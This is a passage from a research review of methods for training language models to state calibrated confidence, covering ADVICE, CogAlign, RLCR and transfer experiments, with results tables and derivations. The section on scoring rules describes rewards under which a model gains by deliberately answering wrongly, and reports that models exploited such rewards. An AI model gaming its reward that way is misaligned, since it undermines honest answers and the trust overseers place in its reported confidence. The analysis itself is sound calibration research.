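A model trained on confidence targets set for each question may still state a confidence that doesn't depend on its answer. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) argue in *ADVICE* that stated confidence hardly depends on the answer in models that haven't been fine-tuned to state their confidence, and that this is a main cause of overconfidence.

Seo and colleagues collected up to 30 different answers to the same question and had the model rate its confidence in each one. They then compared the model's probabilities for the possible ratings across answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, or 0.69, for distributions with no overlap. For Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, most pairs of answers had a divergence close to 0. When giving a rating, the models also attended less to the answer than to the question. Llama and Mistral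 still gave high confidence ratings when the answer was replaced with meaningless padding tokens.

The divergence makes confidence look more independent of the answer than it is. Seo and colleagues treat two distributions as similar if their divergence is at most 0.1. Suppose a model gives one answer the top rating with 90% probability and another with 60% probability, and otherwise gives the bottom rating. Average confidence falls from 90% to 60%, but the divergence is only 0.063. A model that gives every answer the top rating will also have a divergence near 0, whatever the reason for its high ratings.

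The padding result is harder to dismiss, and it conflicts with an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. When they hid the content of the answer from Gemma 3 27B, its confidence fell to the lowest class. Their model was much larger, and they hid the answer in a different way. Both results may be right for the models tested. If so, models differ in how much their stated confidence depends on their answers, and claims about what confidence training adds have to be made separately for each model.

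Seo and colleagues' training method makes confidence depend on the answer. They took trivia questions that the model had answered correctly and paired each right answer with a wrong one that the model had also produced. This gave between 1,000 and 2,000 examples per model. Besides preserving the model's ability to answer, the training had three aims for each pair:

- the two distributions of ratings should differ by a divergence of at least 0.6
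- the right answer should have higher average confidence than the wrong one
- the two average confidences should add up to 100%

Detecting hard questions isn't enough to meet these aims, because both answers in a pair are to the same question. This is an important difference from the GPT-3 and Gemma 3 4B experiments. The table shows results on new trivia questions for this method and *ConfTuner*, which trains stated confidence with a version of the Brier score, without using pairs.

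| Model | AUROC: untrained | AUROC: ADVICE | AUROC: ConfTuner | ECE: untrained | ECE: ADVICE | ECE: ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.562 | 0.770 | 0.663 | 0.169 | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.516 | 0.747 | 0.803 | 0.328 | 0.145 | 0.081 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.527 | 0.774 | 0.827 | 0.219 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

After ADVICE training, the models attended more to the answer when rating it, and their confidence dropped when padding replaced it, as Seo and colleagues intended. But ConfTuner, whose training doesn't compare answers to the same question, had a higher AUROC in two of the three models and a lower ECE in all three. Ignoring the answer therefore can't be the only obstacle to good confidence on trivia, where knowing which questions are hard already helps a lot.

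One of Seo and colleagues' ablations bears on amplification, although they don't discuss it in those terms. They trained models to make the ratings of right and wrong answers differ, using a symmetric divergence, so a model that gave wrong answers higher confidence would have met this aim equally well. On trivia, Gemma was about 71% accurate and Llama about 78%, so the best constant confidence would give Brier scores of about 0.21 and 0.17. The models scored 0.167 and 0.142 (lower is better), so both must have ended up giving right answers higher confidence on average.

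The simplest explanation is that the models already rated right answers very slightly higher before training, and training amplified that difference. But the experiment covered only two models, the estimate assumes that accuracy was the same as after the full training, and the models were also being trained on the right answers, which could have favoured those answers. The experiment also doesn't show whether the initial difference came from the answers' correctness or from something that goes with it, such as fluency.

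### Consistency first, accuracy later

How training progresses can also help distinguish a new readout from a new feature. A model should quickly learn to read out information it already has, and the readout should work on many subjects, while a feature built from the training examples should take longer to learn and work mainly on similar questions.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, found both patterns. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. A linear probe read this prediction from the last layer, so the models didn't have to put it into words. The training adjusted both the network and the probe, so both h and w could change.

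Yax and colleagues compared the prediction with two quantities. Accuracy is the probability the model gives to the right option. Output consistency is high when the model concentrates its probability on one option, right or wrong:

output consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Here H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. If a model gives one of four options 90% and divides the rest equally, its output consistency is 0.69. Its accuracy is 0.90 if that option is right and 0.03 if it is wrong.

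Early in training, the models learned to predict their output consistency, and this carried over to other subjects. They learned to predict accuracy separately from consistency only later, and mostly on questions close to the training data. On medical questions, for example, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The predictions were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option.

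A model's consistency is a property of its own output distribution, so the model can estimate it without new knowledge. The early stage therefore looks like a readout of existing information, while the later stage looks more like a new feature or a memory of which topics are hard. This is an inference from the predictions, since a quickly learned signal could also be new. The same training run may both amplify existing information and add new information, and the amplified part may be unable to detect errors that the model makes confidently.

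### Comparing activations before and after confidence training

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, come closer to observing amplification by comparing a model's activations before and after confidence training. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding a stated confidence p with 2p − p² if the answer was right and −p² if it was wrong. This reward is the negative of the answer's Brier score, plus 1 if the answer was right, so it is a proper scoring rule. At any confidence above zero, it is also higher for a right answer than for a wrong one, so it encourages better answers too.

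On factual questions, accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%, while expected calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Giving every answer the same confidence would produce a Brier score of at least 0.230 at the new accuracy, so the training did more than lower the model's average confidence. In a separate comparison, the share of wrong answers with a confidence above 50% fell from 88.5% to 3.2%. Rescaling the original model's confidences with a single temperature parameter reduced that share only to 69.4%.

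Guo and colleagues converted each layer's activations at the confidence token into predicted digits. Before training, the model ended up putting most of its probability on high digits for both right and wrong answers. After training, the probability shifted to low digits in the late layers for many wrong answers. Training changed the model's token probabilities mainly at the confidence digit and left the preceding reasoning largely unchanged.

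They also compared the activations as a whole using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two networks arrange the same inputs in a similar way. For two sets of activations X and Y, each with its average subtracted, the usual linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the arrangements are identical up to rotation and overall scale. At the confidence token, CKA stayed close to 1 in every layer. Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a confidence-related structure that the model already had.

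CKA can't support this conclusion alone, because it mostly reflects the directions along which activations vary most. Suppose activations have two coordinates, one with a variance of 100 and the other, the correctness signal, with a variance of 1. CKA is 0.997 if training triples the correctness signal, and 0.9999 if training replaces it with an unrelated feature of the same size. Adding a constant vector to every activation leaves CKA at exactly 1, because CKA subtracts the averages first. A value near 1 is therefore compatible with all four changes in the formula, though it does indicate that training didn't reorganise the model's main representations.

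In the same study, training a model to write a marker of uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning had a different effect. CKA fell progressively in the late layers, although the two kinds of training changed the weights by similar amounts and in similar places. Guo and colleagues infer that the marker required a new internal state, while stated confidence did not. But the model always has to write a digit after its answer, whereas it has to learn when to write a marker during its reasoning. The late layers might need to change for that reason, even if both skills rely on the same signal of uncertainty.

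Guo and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, in which one step of reinforcement learning multiplies the probability of each possible response by exp(ηr), where r is the response's reward and η is the step size. Such a step can make responses more or less likely, but it can't make a response possible if its probability was zero. This excludes very little in practice, since a language model gives some probability to almost any text. Real training also changes weights that all responses share, which could build new features. Guo and colleagues describe their analysis as a local account, not an exact description of training.

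The argument does point to a practical limit, which *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also identifies. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model states. If a model says 100% in 999 of 1,000 attempts, a batch of eight attempts at a question will contain a lower value less than 1% of the time, so training will rarely have anything better to reinforce. To fix this, the paper first widens the range of stated values with supervised training. Cacioli's filter caused the same problem in supervised training by removing the low targets. In both cases, a model could have an excellent internal signal and still fail to learn to report it, so a failed training run is poor evidence that the signal is missing.

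Gemma 3 4B would be convenient for a direct test of amplification, because Cacioli trained probes on it before the confidence training. If ablating the original correctness direction in the trained model lowered its AUROC from 0.774 to near the original 0.554, the new skill would depend on a signal that existed before training.

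## How training on stated confidence carries over to new tasks

Few researchers have compared a model's activations before and after confidence training, so the case for a latent signal still depends heavily on the argument that Lin, Hilton and Evans made about GPT-3. If a model learns to state its confidence on some questions and then does it well on different ones, it probably learned to report something it already represented. Later experiments tested newer models on a much wider range of questions. What they reveal depends on what changes between training and testing:

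- The subject can change. For example, a model trains on trivia and then rates its answers to legal questions.
- The confidence task can change. A model trains by rating single answers and then has to choose which of two questions it is more likely to get right.
- The form of output can change. A model trains on percentages and then has to hedge in words, or mark the doubtful claims in a long text.

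If stated confidence always depended on the same signal and training strengthened that signal, we would expect an improvement in all three cases.

### Labels based on agreement between answers

Lin and colleagues labelled each training example with the model's average accuracy on that type of question. Most later supervised methods sample several answers to each question and base the label on how often the answers agree.

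Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, sampled 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions. They fitted a curve that converts an answer's share of the samples into its chance of being right, and divided that chance into five levels, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". If a model gives an answer 70 times out of 100, and answers with that share are right about half the time, the label is "medium confidence". They then fine-tuned the model to add the label after its answer. Two answers to the same question can get different labels, which was impossible with Lin and colleagues' averages.

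| Model and test | AUROC: prompted | AUROC: trained | Accuracy: prompted | Accuracy: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, exam questions | 0.587 | 0.693 | 63.7% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, exam questions | 0.548 | 0.743 | 61.3% | 53.2% |
| Ministral 8B, social situations | 0.539 | 0.632 | 72.1% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, social situations | 0.545 | 0.784 | 68.5% | 65.3% |

The trained models were much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but they answered fewer questions correctly. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the training data included wrong answers, which provide examples of low confidence but also teach the model to make mistakes. In a smaller model, allowing two wrong answers per question raised AUROC from 0.723 to 0.751 and lowered accuracy from 52.9% to 44.9%. Hager and colleagues tested each model only on the kind of question it had trained on,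 and left new subjects to future work.

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) tested new subject areas. They also varied the confidence task, which earlier work, including a 2024 study by Kapoor and colleagues, had not done. They sampled ten answers per question from GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B and measured consistency, the share of answers that matched the most common one. Each question's confidence label was the model's accuracy on all questions with the same consistency, plus a little random noise. The table shows results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on exam questions, school maths and trivia together.

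| Test questions | AUROC: before | AUROC: after | ECE: before | ECE: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| School maths | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Trivia | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Common misconceptions (new) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Medicine (new) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Law (new) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

AUROC rose on all three new subjects, and the average gain was about a third of that on the trained subjects. Accuracy hardly changed, so the gain did not come from the answers becoming easier to rate.

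Calibration carried over less reliably and got worse on misconceptions. The choice of training questions may explain this. Steyvers and colleagues removed many questions that the model had answered the same way all ten times, so that the training data would include enough examples of low confidence. This lowered the accuracy in the training data and may have taught the model to be underconfident on other tasks. It also makes the improvement on trained subjects look larger. An ECE of 0.75 with most confidences around 90% means the model got no more than about a fifth of the school maths questions right.

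Steyvers and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1-mini on raw consistency, without converting it to accuracy. ECE was much higher, between 0.25 and 0.40 after training on all three subjects, but AUROC was about the same as before, at 0.69 on exam questions, 0.78 on maths and 0.87 on trivia. This training uses no information about which answers are right. The model must have learned to estimate, while giving a single answer, how much its answers would vary over ten attempts. That variation is a property of the untrained model, so this is some of the better evidence that confidence training teaches a model to report something about itself. Yax and colleagues likewise found that models quickly learn to predict their own consistency. But answers vary more on hard questions, so a model could learn to predict much of this variation from signs that a question is hard.

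### A target meant to capture internal belief

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampling to Cognition*, argue that a model's accuracy over several attempts is a poor measure of what it believes. If it gives the same wrong answer ten times, it has a firm misconception. If it gives ten different wrong answers, it is confused. Its accuracy is 0 in both cases. Their training method, CogAlign, uses a target that separates them:

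target = 0.25 × (1 − d) × (1 − E), if a = 0

target = a + 0.25 × (1 − a) × E, if a > 0

Here *a* is the share of right answers, *d* is the share of refusals, and *E* is the entropy of the wrong answers, divided by its largest possible value. When *a* is above 0, *E* counts refusals as another kind of wrong answer. With ten samples, ten identical wrong answers give a target of 25% and ten different ones give 0%. Five right answers and five identical wrong ones give 50%, which rises to 59% if the wrong answers are all different.

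Li and colleagues describe the target as the model's internal confidence, but they calculate it from sampled answers and an answer key, not from the model's activations. A model that gives the same answer ten times gets a target of 100% if the answer is right and 25% if it is wrong, though a measure of internal confidence should be the same in both cases.

CogAlign trains Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for stating a confidence close to the target and adding a small bonus for a right answer. The table compares CogAlign with a version that uses only the share of right answers as the target, and with Rewarding Doubt, an earlier method based on a logarithmic scoring rule. "Trained" averages two datasets, on trivia and common sense, and "new" averages four others, on science, sport, multi-step reasoning and mixed school science.

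| Model and method | AUROC: trained | AUROC: new | ECE: trained | ECE: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 0.594 | 0.559 | 0.265 | 0.275 |
| Llama, share of right answers | 0.614 | 0.642 | 0.102 | 0.089 |
| Llama, Rewarding Doubt | 0.621 | 0.645 | 0.098 | 0.095 |
| Llama, CogAlign | 0.642 | 0.654 | 0.075 | 0.066 |
| Mistral, untrained | 0.610 | 0.571 | 0.273 | 0.234 |
| Mistral, share of right answers | 0.702 | 0.667 | 0.148 | 0.106 |
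| Mistral, Rewarding Doubt | 0.627 | 0.645 | 0.153 | 0.095 |
| Mistral, CogAlign | 0.727 | 0.692 | 0.078 | 0.061 |

CogAlign's ECE is slightly lower on the new subjects than on the trained ones, but stating the same confidence for every answer would have produced equally good calibration there. After training, both models answered about 70% of the questions on the trained subjects correctly. If they had stated 70% confidence for every answer on the new subjects, their average ECE there would have been 0.066 for Llama and 0.056 for Mistral. The new datasets are about as hard as the old ones, so good calibration on them requires no information about individual questions.

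The rise in AUROC is more informative, because a model can't produce it by stating the same confidence every time. CogAlign raised AUROC on new subjects by 0.095 in Llama and 0.121 in Mistral. Training on the simpler target produces most of the same improvement, so most of it doesn't depend on a special measure of belief. Since all answers to a question share one target, a model that detects hard questions could get the full reward for matching that target.

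Li and colleagues also compared questions that the model always answered correctly with questions that it always got wrong in many different ways. After CogAlign training, the average stated confidence was 9.1 out of 10 on the easy set and 5.4 on the hard one, a gap of 3.7 points, compared with 1.2 points with the simpler target. The test favours CogAlign because Li and colleagues selected the hard questions by the same entropy that is used to calculate its target. The target for those questions was at most 0.5 out of 10, so an average of 5.4 is still far too high.

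### Why honest confidence earns the highest reward

Reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule needs no target confidence, because the reward depends only on the stated confidence and whether the answer is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If q is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

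R = z − (q − z)²

Guo and colleagues used the same reward in the experiment where they compared activations. A right answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is 0 when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so a model gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability. When p is 60%, for example, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating either 30% or 90% gives 0.27. A model that states p gets an average reward of p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so it also gets more reward by giving the best available answer.

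The z at the start of the reward is essential because without it, the same honest model would earn −0.24 on average but could earn 0 by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding z doesn't remove this incentive to answer wrongly under every scoring rule. With a logarithmic rule, a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). An honest model's expected reward is then negative whenever p is below about 65%, so deliberate errors would still earn a higher reward on hard questions.

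Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this problem. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. Stating p can only be best if a small change in q makes no difference to the expected reward at that point:

p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0

An honest model's expected reward then changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). This reward must never fall as p rises, so a right answer must always earn at least as much as a wrong answer with the same confidence. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, we only need to check this as confidence approaches 0. If we multiply the squared term in RLCR by k, a right answer at 0% confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so k can be at most 1, the value Damani and colleagues use. Tan and colleagues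 report that models learned to exploit unsafe rewards on some practical datasets.

They also found that the choice of safe reward affects whether a model errs towards overconfidence or underconfidence. RLCR penalises both equally, since its penalty is (q − p)². Other safe rewards penalise one more than the other, and models trained on them tended to err in the direction that was penalised less. A change in average confidence after training can therefore come from the reward rather than from anything the model represents.

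In these formulas, p depends on the information the model uses. Suppose that half of a model's answers to some type of question have a 90% chance of being right and the other half have a 10% chance. A model that recognises only the type should state 50%, which earns 0.25 on average. A model that can tell the two kinds of answer apart earns (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 0.41. Unlike averaged labels, the reward therefore encourages a model to use information about individual answers. But the reward is the same whether that information comes from a latent signal, a new feature or the length of the question.

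### How far scoring-rule training carries over

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs so the model would sometimes lack the evidence. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and how confident it was. They then tested it on six other datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

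The probe and the separate classifier in the table were both trained to rate answers from the model that received the correctness-only reward. The probe reads that model's last layer. The classifier is a second copy of Qwen that reads the question and the full solution.

| Source of confidence | AUROC: HotpotQA | AUROC: new | ECE: HotpotQA | ECE: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, base model | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
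| Stated, correctness-only reward | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Stated, RLCR | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR's ability to rank answers carried over almost completely, but its calibration did not. The model can't have relied only on noticing missing paragraphs, because maths problems don't come with paragraphs that could be missing. Transfer was weaker when Damani and colleagues trained on maths instead, with an AUROC of 0.67 on maths and 0.60 on other subjects. A separate classifier scored much higher on maths (0.78) but lower on other subjects (0.55).

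The classifier is a useful control because it started from the same base model and read the same kind of text, so it could learn the same visible signs of difficulty. If RLCR had learned only those signs, the classifier should have done about as well on new tasks. RLCR's advantage suggests that having the same model produce and rate an answer helps. Damani and colleagues suggest that sharing one network lets the rating use representations from the solution, but they also offer two other explanations: the model can reason about its uncertainty in writing, and it has to keep adjusting its confidence as its accuracy improves during training.

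Damani and colleagues test only the written analysis. Without it, the RLCR model's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on the new subjects. Adding an analysis to the model trained with the correctness-only reward lowered its ECE on the new subjects from 0.46 to 0.39. So some of the improvement comes from information that the model works out in writing after it answers and may not have represented when it answered. Most of the improvement in calibration remains without the analysis, though they don't report AUROC for this test.

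The linear probe's poor result is weak evidence against a latent signal, because the probe read only the last layer, and Cohen and colleagues found the most information in middle layers. The same model's token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, so its output contained information about correctness that its stated confidence did not reflect at all.

RLCR's confidence also depends on the answer, not just the question. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence. If confidence depended only on the question, all the votes would have equal weight, as in an ordinary majority vote. On average over the seven datasets, the weighted vote was more accurate than the majority vote. However, when the model gave several incompatible answers to a question on the new subjects, its confidences in them often added up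 to more than 100%.

Later work found less improvement from the same reward. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B on maths. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. It had mostly moved its confidence between a few high values.

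Wang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of low confidence values to reinforce. Training adjusts each value in proportion to how often the model states it, and before training, Qwen3-8B and two other models stated confidence below 50% less than 5% of the time.

The supervised training that they add before reinforcement learning uses the target

target = ½ × (share of right answers to the question) + ½ × z

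If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, its right solutions get a confidence target of 70% and its wrong ones get 20%. The targets average 40% (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20%), so they are calibrated for the problem, and they also separate right answers from wrong ones. The model learns low confidence from its wrong solutions without learning to imitate their reasoning. Across 16 tests in maths and general reasoning, this preparation improved both calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the reward used by Damani and colleagues but also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

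### Rating one answer and comparing two questions

Steyvers and colleagues trained separate models on a second confidence task, in which the model sees two questions and chooses the one it is more likely to answer correctly. The training label was the question with the higher consistency. They then tested each model on both tasks. The table averages GPT-4.1-mini's results over the three new subjects. The first comparison column shows how often the model chose the question with the higher consistency. The second covers only pairs where the model answered exactly one question correctly, and shows how often it chose the question it got right.

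| Training | Rating: AUROC | Comparison: higher consistency | Comparison: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Rating only | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Comparison only | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Training on either task alone improved performance on that task in new subjects but did not reliably improve performance on the other. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that models learn the two tasks as separate routines rather than expressing one signal in two ways.

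The results vary more by subject than this conclusion suggests. After training on ratings, GPT-4.1-mini was more likely to choose the question it answered correctly in medicine (0.74, up from 0.66) and law (0.74, up from 0.70), but less likely to do so on misconceptions. The paper's pooled estimate is no change (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.03).

The failure is evidence against training amplifying the internal signal itself, but not against it amplifying the signal's effect on the stated percentage. Suppose each question has an activation with two coordinates. The first is 1 if the model will answer correctly and −1 if it won't, and the second is 1 or −1 at random. To compare two questions, the model scores each as half its first coordinate plus its second, and chooses the one with the higher score. When it can answer only one of them, it chooses that one 75% of the time. If training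 on ratings triples the first coordinate, the model chooses correctly every time, even though the training included no comparisons. If training changes only the weights that turn the activation into a percentage, accuracy on comparisons stays at 75%.

A stronger signal should therefore help with any task that already uses it, while a new readout should help only with the task that uses that readout. The lack of transfer suggests that training mostly changed readouts, or added features that only one task uses. This result doesn't rule out a single correctness direction that both tasks could use.

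Another possible explanation is that the two tasks came at different points. GPT-4.1-mini stated its rating after its answer, but it chose between two questions before answering either. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma evaluates its answer just after giving it. A model can't use such an evaluation before it has an answer, so it would have to compare the questions by predicting how well it would answer them. It could have an excellent signal about its finished answers and still compare unanswered questions badly. Having the model compare two of its finished answers would remove this difference.

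Training on both tasks gave the best ratings in both models, which suggests that the tasks have something in common. However, the combined training also used more examples. In Llama, it improved ratings but lowered the comparison score to 0.66, from 0.69 with comparison training alone.

### Numbers, hedges and long text

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to hedge in ordinary sentences without using an answer key. They sampled ten responses to each question in PopQA and measured what share of the other samples were compatible with each response. They converted that share into a phrase, from "impossible" to "certain", and had another language model work the phrase into the response.

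They scored the models with the measure that Yona, Aharoni and Geva proposed. For each response, the score is 1 minus the gap between how certain the response sounds and how consistent the model is. They averaged the scores within ten bands of consistency and then across the bands. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because its gap is close to 0 in the highest band and close to 1 in the lowest. The table shows results for OLMo 2 13B.

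| Model | PopQA (trained) | NQ-Open | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Prompt asking for hedges | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Trained to hedge | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The skill carried over almost completely, although the model's accuracy was far higher on TriviaQA than on PopQA. Since each band of consistency counts equally, the model couldn't have achieved this by hedging every answer to the same degree. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that the new datasets aren't strictly outside the training domain, since all three consist of short factual questions. The measure also rewards firmly stated misconceptions, so it doesn't show how well the hedges predict mistakes.

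When Eikema and colleagues used different phrases for the nine levels of certainty, the trained model scored 0.80 on PopQA, so the exact words matter little. Lin and colleagues had found the same when they used arbitrary names as confidence labels. But in both cases the researchers retrained the model for each vocabulary. The results therefore show that training can connect many kinds of output to confidence, but they don't show that a model trained on one kind can use another.

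The same limitation applies to other forms of output. Hager and colleagues both trained and tested their models on five verbal labels. Eikema and colleagues also trained a version that gives a number, but through an extra output layer rather than as text. Two other methods train directly on long text. Band and colleagues (2024), cited by Eikema and colleagues, combined supervised and reinforcement learning to make hedges match accuracy. Zhang and colleagues (2026), as described by Tan and colleagues, attach a confidence to each sentence and reward it with a logarithmic score.

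One could test transfer by training a model to state its confidence only as percentages, then measuring whether its hedges predict its errors better than before. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* found that how often a model wrongly expressed certainty differed greatly between formats, so there is little reason to assume an improvement in one format would appear in the others. Long text would be a harder test, because the model would have to evaluate each claim as it writes and keep those evaluations separate.

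### From transfer to a latent signal

Success on new subjects is the best-supported kind of transfer, but three different things could cause it:

- The model learned an average level of confidence that also suits the new questions. AUROC rules this out as a full explanation when researchers measure it within each dataset.
- The model learned to give low confidence to questions that look hard, using cues that occur in many subjects.
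- The model learned to report a signal about whether its own answer is right.

A model could learn both cues about a question's difficulty and a signal about its own answer during pretraining, so transfer from either would support a broad version of the latent feature hypothesis. Only transfer from the signal about its answer would support the claim that stated confidence reflects the model's own uncertainty. The weighted voting result is evidence that a model trained with RLCR uses more than difficulty cues, because all the answers in a vote are to the same question. But the model could still be recognising implausible answers as any other model might.

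Researchers could check this by training one copy of Llama on labels from its own consistency and another on labels from Qwen's, then testing how well each predicts Llama's errors in new subjects. If the labels from Qwen work just as well, the transfer doesn't depend on anything specific to Llama. The results in *Generalized Correctness Models* make this outcome seem likely, but they concern predictors built to predict correctness, not models that state their confidence as they answer.

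Training on one task can fail to carry over to another even if both use the same signal, so testing for a shared direction requires an intervention. Researchers could train a Llama model on both ratings and comparisons, ablate the original correctness direction, and repeat both tasks on new subjects. If both tasks depend on that direction, performance on both should drop.
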